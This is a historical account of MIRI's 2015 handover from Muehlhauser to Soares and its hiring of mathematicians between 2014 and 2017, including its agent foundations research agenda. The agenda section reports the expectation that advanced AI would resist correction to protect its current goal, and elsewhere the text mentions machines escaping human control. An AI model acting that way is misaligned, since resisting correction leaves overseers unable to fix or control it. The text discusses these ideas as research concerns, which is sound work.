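# MIRI's 2015 change of leadership and the growth of its mathematics research staff, 2014–2017

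## MIRI before 2015: from public advocacy to mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, its staff have worked on how to keep artificial intelligence safe once it becomes smarter than people. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, or how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Between 2014 and 2017, MIRI changed its executive director, hired mathematicians and computer scientists, and raised more money to pay them. This growth came after MIRI, which had been known mainly for essays and conferences, turned to mathematics in 2013.

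### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded MIRI with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" is a popular name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, and the founders at first meant to build such a machine themselves. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, the institute stated in tax filings that its mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute came to call its goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI with humane values.

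Little engineering came of this. The institute launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. After moving from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, it put most of its effort into persuasion. It held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI, at Stanford in May 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 started the discussion site LessWrong. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter novel about a scientifically minded Harry, and several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute through it.

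The management was weaker than the writing. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

### Karnofsky's critique

Luke Muehlhauser came to the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky published the most thorough criticism the institute had yet received, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. He had written on the GiveWell Blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong place to give, and the LessWrong post explained his reasons at length.

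Karnofsky doubted, first, that anyone could make a Friendly AI safe. He imagined a team writing a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how good it is. A hundred brilliant people check the formula, and the team then switches on a vastly superior machine to maximise the score. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because the team would be relying entirely on a theory that nobody had been able to test.

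Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool scores possible actions and displays the best one, as Google Maps does with routes, while an "agent" carries out the best action itself. He expected a very intelligent tool to be extremely useful and much less dangerous. Finally, he found the institute's picture of the future too specific. It required a sudden jump to general intelligence, and he thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or close to meaningless.

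Yudkowsky disputed the point about tools in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He replied that "tool" is an English label, and that the mathematics of a tool is not much easier to get right than that of an agent, even though a tool sounds safer. A systems administrator added that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question, then gave them the power to act unsupervised once they answered reliably. His experience is a good reason to doubt that tools would stay tools, but it does not address Karnofsky's narrower suggestion that people might use a tool to work out how to build a safe agent.

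There was less dispute about management. Karnofsky complained of the theft, the lack of goals by which to measure the institute, and a staff who seemed to spend their time on LessWrong posts and "rationality training" instead of the theory they said the world needed. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, largely agreed with his criticism of the institute's past competence. He wrote in the comments that he had no management experience and worked by reading what experts advised, consulting people who had solved the same problem, and doing what they said. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

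Some of the repairs came before Karnofsky's post, including a donor database, a strategic plan and a consolidated set of bank accounts that three or four people checked. Muehlhauser gave much of the credit for the accounts to Amy Willey, whom the institute had hired in December 2009. The larger changes came afterwards. In mid-2012 the institute opened talks with Singularity University, a separate organisation that wanted to buy the Summit. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute provisionally decided at that time to cut back its outreach. The sale closed in December, and the Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The rationality training went to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

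These steps addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's activities did not match its goals. It is less clear whether his post caused them. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters in 2013 that the institute had aimed to focus on research for roughly a decade, and the reasons he gave for the change mostly concerned where a small group could be useful.

### The turn of 2013

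The institute changed its name first. Singularity University, which had bought the Summit, wanted no confusion between the two brands, so on 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had warned they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan.

The change of work followed in April with *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, had begun to speak publicly about AI risk with a prestige MIRI could not match, so Muehlhauser left most of the outreach to them. For research, he could choose forecasting and strategy, philosophy, or mathematics. Good strategic work was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it, and it rested on assumptions that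 other academics might not share. But a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring why MIRI thinks it important. In an encouraging first sign, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

That result came out of a week-long workshop in November 2012 with four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Alfred Tarski had proved that no consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. The participants worked around his theorem with a logic that gives sentences probabilities. Such workshops cost about $5,000 each, and Muehlhauser preferred them to hiring until he knew what produced good work. MIRI had held six by the end of 2013.

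In the research part of *2013 in Review*, he estimated that about as much public Friendly AI research had come out that year as in all previous years combined. The earlier total was low, though, and seven of the ten technical papers of 2013 were unusually short reports from a single December workshop.

MIRI also used the workshops to find researchers to hire. Benya Fallenstein had attended four of them. Nate Soares, a Google employee, worked through much of MIRI's reading list before attending the December 2013 workshop, and MIRI offered him a job soon after. Muehlhauser announced the two hires to supporters at a party in March 2014 and invited them to note the date as the day MIRI began building its Friendly AI team. Fallenstein and Soares started in April.

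### The agent foundations agenda

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser wrote that AI researchers who had come to think the problem might be important were now asking what they and their students could do about it. MIRI had no document to give them, and it had also found that newcomers struggled to contribute at workshops without better introductions to the material.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the missing document, and MIRI released it on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It is better known by its later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. "Agent foundations" became the name of the whole programme, which sought mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should draw conclusions, make decisions and trust its own reasoning.

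Soares and Fallenstein argued for beginning with theory because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system that can find solutions its designers never imagined. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an automated search procedure, given the task of designing an oscillator, produced a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Their model for the theory they wanted was computer chess, which had a description of ideal play when nobody had an equivalent for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the full tree, but a programmer can use Shannon's description to understand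 what a practical shortcut is approximating.

Four of the agenda's problems come up repeatedly in MIRI's later history. One is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that logic already settles. For example, the price labels a shopper has seen determine her total, but until she adds them up she can only judge that it is probably under fifty pounds. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent her judgement because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what she knows, which is not true of any real machine.

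Decision theory is the study of what it means to choose well. The right choice usually looks obvious, but less so when other people can predict it. Suppose a man about to emigrate asks a friend for a loan, and she knows him well enough to tell whether he will repay it. Once he is abroad, keeping the money looks like the better option. But if he reasoned that way, she would not have lent it to him. The problem is greater for software, because one program may be able to read another's code.

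The agenda's third problem, Vingean reflection, is how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, including improved versions of itself. A student entering medical school cannot say which treatments she will prescribe in ten years, but she trusts that her later self will know more and still want her patients to recover. Such trust is difficult to formalize because of Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can already prove P. A consistent system cannot prove 0 = 1, so it also cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable in general. Suppose an agent that acts only when it can prove the action safe is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule and the same logic. It would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, which Löb's theorem prevents. MIRI's researchers called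 this the Löbian obstacle.

Corrigibility is an agent's acceptance of correction. A corrigible agent lets people reach it, stops when they ask, and tells them about problems it finds. Soares and Fallenstein expected advanced AI systems to have a reason to avoid correction by default, because an agent that lets people change its goal is less likely to achieve the goal it has now. The term comes from a paper the two wrote with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, that the same paper introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem" for what they had been calling the Friendly AI problem.

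The agenda also covered how an agent should model a world it is part of, and how it might learn what people value.

The agenda and Karnofsky's critique share the premise that a small mistake in a superintelligent system could be catastrophic and that nobody could safely test for it in advance. Karnofsky had concluded that no theory could be relied on so heavily without experiments, while Soares and Fallenstein thought the theory had to come first. They still assumed that the dangerous systems would be agents. GiveWell's staff, in their review of the field, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), still thought it plausible that powerful non-agents would arrive earlier and change the problem.

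### A team of three and a new audience

At the end of 2014, MIRI's technical research staff were Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. GiveWell put the annual budget at about $1 million. Donors gave $1,237,557 during the year, well below a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser admitted that the research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because he lacked the staff to run new recruitment efforts. MIRI produced 14 technical papers and reports that year. It also paid for study groups in other cities, called MIRIx, where mathematicians and computer scientists could work through its research problems.

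The audience for this work was growing faster than MIRI was, mostly through other people's efforts. In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, published the book *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that machines much smarter than people could escape human control and might cause human extinction. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk raised the same worry in the newspapers. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz funded a hundred-year study at Stanford of AI's social effects. Muehlhauser (2015) noted in *January 2015 Newsletter* that two of the study's 18 listed research areas amounted to MIRI's own subject.

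From 2 to 5 January 2015, the newly formed Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet people who worried about long-term risk. The organisers admitted no press and, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, kept the meeting private until it was over. Musk came, as did the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares went for MIRI. Soares had written six papers for the technical agenda, which MIRI had compiled with this meeting in mind. He arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous at all, but he wrote that summer in *An Astounding Year* that he found a consensus quickly forming that serious problems lay ahead.

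An open letter followed, calling for research to keep increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". The accompanying list of research priorities cited MIRI's work extensively, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. Soares, writing just before a fundraiser, called the conference the turning point. GiveWell, whose staff had also attended, was more cautious. It could not tell how many of the letter's signers thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching, because the letter also covered many other topics. Still, the change from the previous summer was large. Soares estimated that fewer than five people in the world were working on alignment full-time when Bostrom's book appeared.

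MIRI had already made plans in 2014 to enlarge its research team. Malo Bourgon (2016) recalled in *2015 in review* that the response to the book and the conference suggested MIRI could move faster, though nobody there yet knew how much faster.

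## The handover from Luke Muehlhauser to Nate Soares in 2015

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell and that Soares would succeed him. Soares, who had been on MIRI's staff for about fourteen months, became executive director on 1 June, the day Muehlhauser started at GiveWell.

### Why Muehlhauser left

In 2015, Open Philanthropy was still a project within GiveWell, newer than GiveWell's charity recommendations. It looked for good causes where the evidence was thinner, including the risks of advanced AI, and later became a major funder of MIRI. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its staff profile *Luke Muehlhauser* gives 2015 as the year he joined.

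In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser gave his "passion for doing research" as his reason for stepping down. He had held a research post at the institute in 2011, when the board asked him to run it, and had been reluctant to give up that post. He mentioned no disagreement with MIRI and promised to keep donating and to remain a close adviser. In the *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser 2015), he repeated that his enthusiasm for MIRI's work was as strong as ever.

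Muehlhauser's later career fits the reason he gave for leaving, though people rarely air disagreements in a farewell letter to donors. He spent his first years in the new job as a research analyst and then a senior research analyst, studying forecasting, animal consciousness, global catastrophic risks and questions in the social sciences. MIRI had less room for such work after 2013, when he chose mathematics over forecasting and strategy as its main research.

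He also knew his new employer well. In early 2014, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had a long email exchange with Karnofsky, the GiveWell director who had criticised the institute in 2012, about how much the far future should count (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014). Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" on the subject, and explained that he had found his own view hard to put into words.

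### Why the board chose Soares

The board, which included Muehlhauser, backed Soares unanimously. Muehlhauser called him "our top choice" and praised his commitment, technical ability, work ethic, quick learning and strategic thinking. He also thought Soares worked well with others and communicated clearly. The board based its judgment on a little over a year of Soares's full-time work.

Soares stayed at Google for a time after his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 and became a research associate, an outside collaborator who worked on MIRI's problems in his spare time. When someone asked him online why he had not left, he replied that he gave MIRI a fair portion of his salary and was not yet confident that his research was worth more than his donations. He added that if MIRI did start paying for new full-time researchers, he should not be at the top of the list.

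In *Introductions*, Soares says he wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so as a full-time research fellow, half of them as primary author. He also put together MIRI's research guide for students and attended five conferences besides the one in Puerto Rico, speaking at three of them. MIRI's *Our Team* credits him as the primary author of most of the agent foundations agenda, so the board was appointing the person who had done the most to write down what MIRI was trying to do.

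Soares had never led an organisation professionally. He had captained a school-level robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres, been president of an entrepreneurs' club and co-founded "a startup or two". The board had taken a similar risk in 2011 with Muehlhauser, who had no management experience. The Timelines wiki credits Muehlhauser with making MIRI more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Soares also took over an institute in better order, because Muehlhauser and the management team had spent the previous year tightening its daily operations. The two men talked at length in the weeks before the change. Muehlhauser still appealed in the announcement for people with significant executive experience, as well as for mathematicians and computer scientists.

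### What Soares meant to change

On 11 June, in his second week, Soares answered questions for three hours on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of MIRI's donors came from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

Soares's two priorities were to enlarge the research team and to have more contact with mainstream academia. The team had to come first, because its three members were running workshops, assessing possible recruits, attending conferences, doing new research, writing it up and trying to publish it. Skilled people were scarcer than money then, but he expected this to change. If MIRI hired a handful of researchers before the end of the year, which he thought quite plausible, its reserves would start to look small and it would be short of money again.

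Journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of what Soares called the "weird AI motivation", and he expected fewer such rejections now that the subject was becoming respectable. He still did not promise more papers in 2015 than in 2014, because his researchers had too little time to write. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, Soares had also asked the LessWrong community, which had provided much of MIRI's early support, to stay with MIRI as it moved "towards the mainstream".

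Soares planned to spend much less time on particular mathematical problems and much more on engaging with academics and on global coordination, meaning agreements between countries and developers about AI. He doubted that this was a break with Muehlhauser, who would probably have pushed towards academia too once the team had grown. Soares had opportunities that had not existed a year earlier.

Muehlhauser had tried to teach Soares that a director should keep automating or outsourcing routine work, attack the biggest constraint before anything else, and trust the advice of people who have done something similar over his own theories. Muehlhauser had taught himself to manage by relying on such advice. Soares said it "remains to be seen" whether he had learned these lessons.

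He left open whether MIRI, once its first team was working well, would grow that team faster or start a second one with a different approach to alignment. Eleven months later, MIRI announced a second research programme, the machine learning agenda.

### The case he made for the research

Several questioners asked what the mathematics was for. Soares hoped that within five years MIRI might have a version of AIXI that could exist in the real world. AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defining an ideally intelligent agent under simplifying assumptions. The standard theory of prediction behind it makes the reasoner larger than the world it reasons about, but a real machine is inside the world and much smaller than it. To show how much was missing, Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he could not write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe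 as possible into diamond, a far simpler goal than anything people actually want. He thought five years wildly optimistic for the full theory and would have been thrilled by concrete progress on any one part of it.

One questioner asked how MIRI could make its work relevant without any advanced AI to test it on. Soares compared MIRI with Andrey Kolmogorov, who formalized probability theory in the twentieth century. Nobody could have told Kolmogorov whether his theory would be useful until he had worked out what "probability" meant. Researchers also get feedback from the mathematics itself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a formal definition of an agent that would be indifferent to certain outcomes, and Fallenstein had shown that such an agent gives in to blackmail. Such feedback can show whether an idea works on paper, but not whether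 the people who build advanced AI will need it. Soares accepted that they might not. MIRI could finish too late, or someone might build a safe system without understanding why it was safe, although he thought this too unlikely to rely on.

Another questioner worried that MIRI's results could help other people build dangerous systems. Soares agreed that they might. A good theory of logical uncertainty, for example, would probably bring advanced AI closer. But he would rather have ten years that ended in systems with solid foundations than twenty years in which developers spent nineteen on makeshift methods and one on patching them. The shorter timeline is better only if developers also use the theory to make their systems safe, which MIRI could not control.

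Soares saw only two routes to a good outcome. Someone could build an aligned AI powerful enough to stop dangerous ones, or governments and developers could coordinate on a very large scale. He thought the first "slightly more promising", but when asked which task was most neglected, he named policy work and international coordination.

### How he measured success

When asked how MIRI judged its own success, Soares said it counted posts on its new research forum, papers written, papers published in conferences and journals, papers in the most prestigious of these, and papers written with outside collaborators. It also counted the conferences its staff attended, its research associates, workshop attendees, and the people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. Its other measures were the size of the research team and progress on the core technical problems. Soares also monitored the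 available funding.

Only one of these measures tracks whether the problems are being solved, and Soares called it "a very fuzzy metric", so MIRI tracked the others too. Most of the others would rise if MIRI hired more people. The number of outsiders who produced results is a better test, because MIRI could not raise it by adding staff, and mathematicians with no job at stake would work on a problem only if they thought it was worth the effort.

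### The cost to research

The promotion took a productive researcher away from research. Soares had written a dozen papers in about a year, many of them with colleagues. That is a large number compared with the 14 papers and reports MIRI produced in all of 2014, although the two periods overlap only partly. Patrick LaVictoire had joined the team of three in March, so Soares's move reduced it from four to three until Jessica Taylor arrived in August.

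It is harder to tell whether the research suffered. In his review of the year, Malo Bourgon wrote that MIRI had made more progress than expected on logical uncertainty, about as much as expected on decision theory and Vingean reflection, and less than expected on error tolerance, the part of the agenda that includes corrigibility. Soares was the lead author of MIRI's main paper on corrigibility, so his move to the leadership role may have contributed. Bourgon suggested other reasons, that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought or might have to wait for a better theory of logical uncertainty. Error tolerance had also been only a mid-level priority.

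Soares still did some mathematics as director. He co-authored two 2016 papers from the logical uncertainty work and continued to develop MIRI's preferred decision theory with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

By December MIRI had six researchers, because it had hired four during the year and lost only Soares, who became its director. He had taken the job partly to recruit researchers, but he deserves credit for at most two of the four hires, since LaVictoire was already there when he took over and Taylor had already accepted. Even two would more than make up for the loss of his own research.

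In July 2016, Bourgon told supporters that the transition "went smoothly", which he saw as evidence of MIRI's robustness. He was then Soares's second-in-command. Before the handover, Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, had congratulated both men on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which had run the Puerto Rico conference, and praised Muehlhauser's leadership. Neither writer was an independent judge, and the donations are better evidence. MIRI received 28 per cent more in 2015 than in 2014, so the change of director does not seem to have driven donors away, although the growth came from new donors and returning ones gave less.

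### Bourgon and the division of the work

Another reason to believe Bourgon is that much of MIRI's management stayed the same. He had joined in early 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario, and only Yudkowsky had been there longer. MIRI (2016) announced on 30 March 2016 that he had become chief operating officer. Soares wrote in the announcement that Muehlhauser had supplied the vision and planning that made MIRI a mature research organisation, while Bourgon had done most of the work of carrying them out. Bourgon had coordinated the first research workshops and set up the immigration process that let MIRI hire Fallenstein and others from abroad. He also planned a one-day fundraising drive in 2014 that raised $171,575.

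Ten months into the job, Soares handed much of the daily management to Bourgon, who as chief operating officer took over the finances, events, internal systems and supervision of the operations staff. Soares expected this to give him more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. In 2023, after a trial that began in February, MIRI made Bourgon chief executive and Soares became president. Soares described the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for many years.

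Soares also wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Bourgon thought he was better suited to some of the work of leading people. These remarks are weak evidence about the summer of 2015, when the field was growing and MIRI was hiring, but they suggest that the board had been right to worry about executive experience. It had chosen a researcher and strategist, and MIRI came to depend on Bourgon for much of the management.

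### Where they are in 2026

Bourgon is still chief executive, according to *Malo Bourgon*, the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of him as a committee member. His job now includes much public argument. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to senators, Bourgon (2023) discussed the dangers of the transition to smarter-than-human AI.

Muehlhauser moved from research to grantmaking and became a managing director at Open Philanthropy, where he led its work on AI governance and policy. In July 2026 he handed most of the US part of this work to Caleb Watney, a new colleague he had helped recruit (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). His own team now focuses on AI governance and international policy.

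Soares remains president of MIRI. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly end human life. In 2015 he gave a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would arrive in five to eighty years, provided no global catastrophe came first. In an interview reported by Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he said he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. He now wants governments to treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons.

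## How MIRI recruited mathematicians in 2015

In June 2015 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Soares whether MIRI was more short of money or people. Soares replied that it was "talent-constrained", but that he could probably fix this within six months. Jessica Taylor had already agreed to start in August, and MIRI was in advanced talks with one or two other researchers. It also had four or five more workshops and a three-week summer school to run.

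### Trying people out

Hardly any experienced alignment researchers existed, so MIRI had to hire mathematicians and programmers from other fields and guess how they would handle unfamiliar problems. In an online Q&A the following year, Taylor described the ideal researcher as someone who can think about "thorny philosophical problems" and break off parts of them to formalize (MIRI 2016). Mathematics students usually work on problems that others have already stated precisely, so a good thesis is weak evidence of this skill.

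In MIRI's experience, seniority was no better as a guide. A questioner in the same session asked whether MIRI had considered hiring an experienced mathematician to supervise the others. It had, but decided that a lack of supervision was not what slowed the research, and that senior mathematicians did not seem more likely to have the right intuitions. MIRI did value writing ability. Soares said in June 2015 that MIRI was "hurting for researchers who can write fast & well", since its staff were producing results faster than they could publish them.

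MIRI watched people work on its problems before offering them a job. As early as March 2014, MIRI (2014) told readers who wanted to join the team to apply for a research workshop. In 2015 it added more steps. A promising newcomer might attend a workshop, spend three weeks at the summer school, post results on a public forum and do paid part-time work before becoming a research fellow, MIRI's term for a full-time member of its core research team. Few people took every step, and the order varied.

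### Six workshops in four months

MIRI's earlier workshops had mostly lasted a week or more, and by May 2014 every participant had attended previous ones. Between May and August 2015, MIRI held six workshops in Berkeley for newcomers, each lasting three days and covering one topic from the agent foundations agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor.

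MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists forty outside participants, five to seven at a time, 35 of whom had never attended a MIRI workshop before. They included graduate students, a physicist from the Perimeter Institute in Canada, philosophers, and programmers from Google, Twitter and Ericsson. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Soares attended all six workshops. The workshops therefore took up eighteen days of nearly the whole research team's time, not counting preparation, during a summer when Soares was already complaining that his researchers had too much to do.

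Participants discussed the open problems and then started projects together. They wrote up many of these projects on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public discussion site that MIRI launched in 2015. MIRI's researchers and collaborators published 139 posts there that year (Bourgon 2016). The forum also helped MIRI recruit, because MIRI could see who kept working on the problems after going home.

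### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program ran for three weeks in July. CFAR, the rationality training organisation, designed it with MIRI to teach mathematicians and AI researchers some alignment research skills. The organisers admitted that it was a last-minute idea, and at first committed to running it only if they found at least fourteen good participants. They charged no fee and set no formal prerequisites, but they looked for mathematical ability. They thought such a course would have been impossible a year earlier, when it was harder to interest strong mathematicians in the risks of AI.

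MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) gives some idea of the format. That year's course lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, took a day off, spent two days learning MIRI's research agenda and then worked together on research for three days.

MIRI found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the 2015 course. It said the main purpose of the course was to give computer scientists new problem-solving skills and a quick introduction to its research, rather than to recruit. MIRI and CFAR held the course for the fifth time in August 2019, according to MIRI.

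### Scott Garrabrant

The full-time researcher was Scott Garrabrant. When he came to the first of the summer's workshops on 4 May, he was working on a mathematics doctorate at UCLA. He was applying ideas from theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting the ways things can be arranged.

At the workshop Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about a difficulty in decision theory. A program choosing between two actions has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But it will take only one, so the statement that it takes the other is false, and in logic a false statement implies everything. The program could therefore prove both that the action it rejects would lead to a wonderful result and that it would lead to a terrible one. Garrabrant's idea was roughly that absurd consequences should take longer to prove than sensible ones, so the length of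 the proofs might distinguish them.

Sam Eisenstat, who was then at Twitter and had attended the same workshop, found a counterexample to Garrabrant's idea and later refuted a revised version. This did not hurt Garrabrant's standing with MIRI, which had seen him propose a precise idea about a vague problem and have it tested in public. MIRI later hired Eisenstat too.

Garrabrant attended the summer fellows course in July and kept posting new results on the forum. On 31 August, less than four months after his first workshop, MIRI (2015) announced that he would join full-time after finishing his doctorate. In the meantime he worked for MIRI as a paid research associate. He probably took this post after accepting the full-time job, because MIRI only began paying its associates after the summer fundraiser, which ended on the day of the announcement.

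He also had collaborators nearby. That autumn he and five co-authors finished a paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Three of them, Siddharth Bhaskar, Abram Demski and Evan Lloyd, were at universities in Los Angeles and had attended workshops that summer. Lloyd presented the paper at a conference in 2016 on behalf of the city's MIRIx study group (MIRI 2016).

MIRI (2015) welcomed Garrabrant to the full-time team in its December newsletter. In 2016 he was the main developer of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that MIRI considers its most important result of the period.

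### LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch

MIRI had known its other three hires of 2015 for much longer. LaVictoire, Taylor and Andrew Critch had all attended the same three-week workshop in April 2013.

LaVictoire joined in March 2015. He had a mathematics doctorate from UC Berkeley and had worked on applied machine learning and data science at Quixey. At the 2013 workshop, participants had improved on his earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In LaVictoire's version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one.

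Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that was the obstacle to trusting a successor. It says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate too, so P would be true. One can prove this from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem P itself is provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Neither will cooperate with a program that doesn't cooperate in return, because it will never find a proof that the other program cooperates, provided that the logic it uses is sound.

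In May, LaVictoire spoke on this work at a decision theory conference in Cambridge that MIRI had helped to organise (MIRI 2015). He also did much to make the summer workshops run smoothly.

Taylor joined on 1 August. She had just finished a computer science master's at Stanford, specialising in machine learning and probabilistic programming (writing programs that compute with uncertain quantities). She had been doing research with MIRI in her spare time for many months. She was the only one of the four without a mathematics doctorate, finished or in progress. In 2016 she began leading MIRI's machine learning agenda.

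Critch joined on 1 September. His Berkeley doctorate was on applying algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that equations define, to models used in machine learning. He had since worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street. He had also co-founded CFAR and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students. MIRI hoped his gift for explaining complex ideas would interest more AI researchers in its work.

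All four hires had attended a workshop before MIRI made them an offer, as Fallenstein and Soares had in 2013. This is good evidence that MIRI could judge people well by working with them, but weaker evidence for the value of the 2015 summer programme, which produced only one of the four. The other three came from contacts MIRI had made under Muehlhauser two years earlier, and Critch already belonged to the same circle through CFAR. If workshops usually took two years to produce a researcher, Soares could not expect most of the benefit of his own workshops before 2017.

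Other organisations also benefited. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike both attended the decision theory workshop in June 2015, and by early 2017 they were working at DeepMind. MIRI cannot take much credit for their interest in AI safety, since Krakovna had already helped found the Future of Life Institute and Leike had been to a MIRI workshop in 2013. But MIRI wanted the field to grow whether or not the new researchers worked in Berkeley.

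### Mihály Bárász

MIRI announced one more hire, Mihály Bárász, on 31 August. He was a former Google engineer with a master's in mathematics from Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, and he had once earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had attended MIRI's first research workshop in 2012 and was the lead author of the paper on cooperating programs from the April 2013 workshop. Bourgon credited the summer's events with the offers to both Bárász and Garrabrant. Bárász is not on the attendance list of any of the six workshops, so he presumably attended the summer fellows course.

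Bárász seems never to have taken up the job. He was supposed to start that autumn, but on 3 December MIRI added a note to the announcement that he had deferred his fellowship until 2016. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) still expected him "at a future date", and in October Bourgon named him as one of two researchers who had signed on but not yet started. In March 2017, MIRI (2017) described two new fellows as the first since 2015, so he had still not joined. His name is also missing from a later staff list, although MIRI warns that the list is incomplete.

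### Paid associates

Some of the people MIRI wanted were not free to move to Berkeley. Before 2015, most of its research associates were unpaid, and they did very different amounts of work. After the summer fundraiser, MIRI began paying associates who would spend a significant part of their time on its problems while staying at another institution. Besides Garrabrant, Bourgon named six people who had made significant contributions as associates that year: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and Kaj Sotala.

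Kosoy is an example of someone MIRI found through a workshop and supported without hiring full-time. She was working at a company called Metaqube when she attended the workshop on logical uncertainty in late May. She then developed, independently of Garrabrant, an approach to the subject based on the theory of how much computation a problem requires. She was still an associate years later.

The associate post led to a full-time job for Demski. He had attended workshops since 2013 while studying for a computer science doctorate at the University of Southern California, and then contributed as an associate for about a year, so MIRI had seen far more of his work than an employer usually sees before making an offer. In the summer of 2016 he accepted a fellowship, to start when he had finished the doctorate.

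MIRI also took on three research interns in 2015. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman tidied up old results for publication, which eased the shortage of writers a little. Jack Gallagher worked on type theory.

### Six researchers instead of ten

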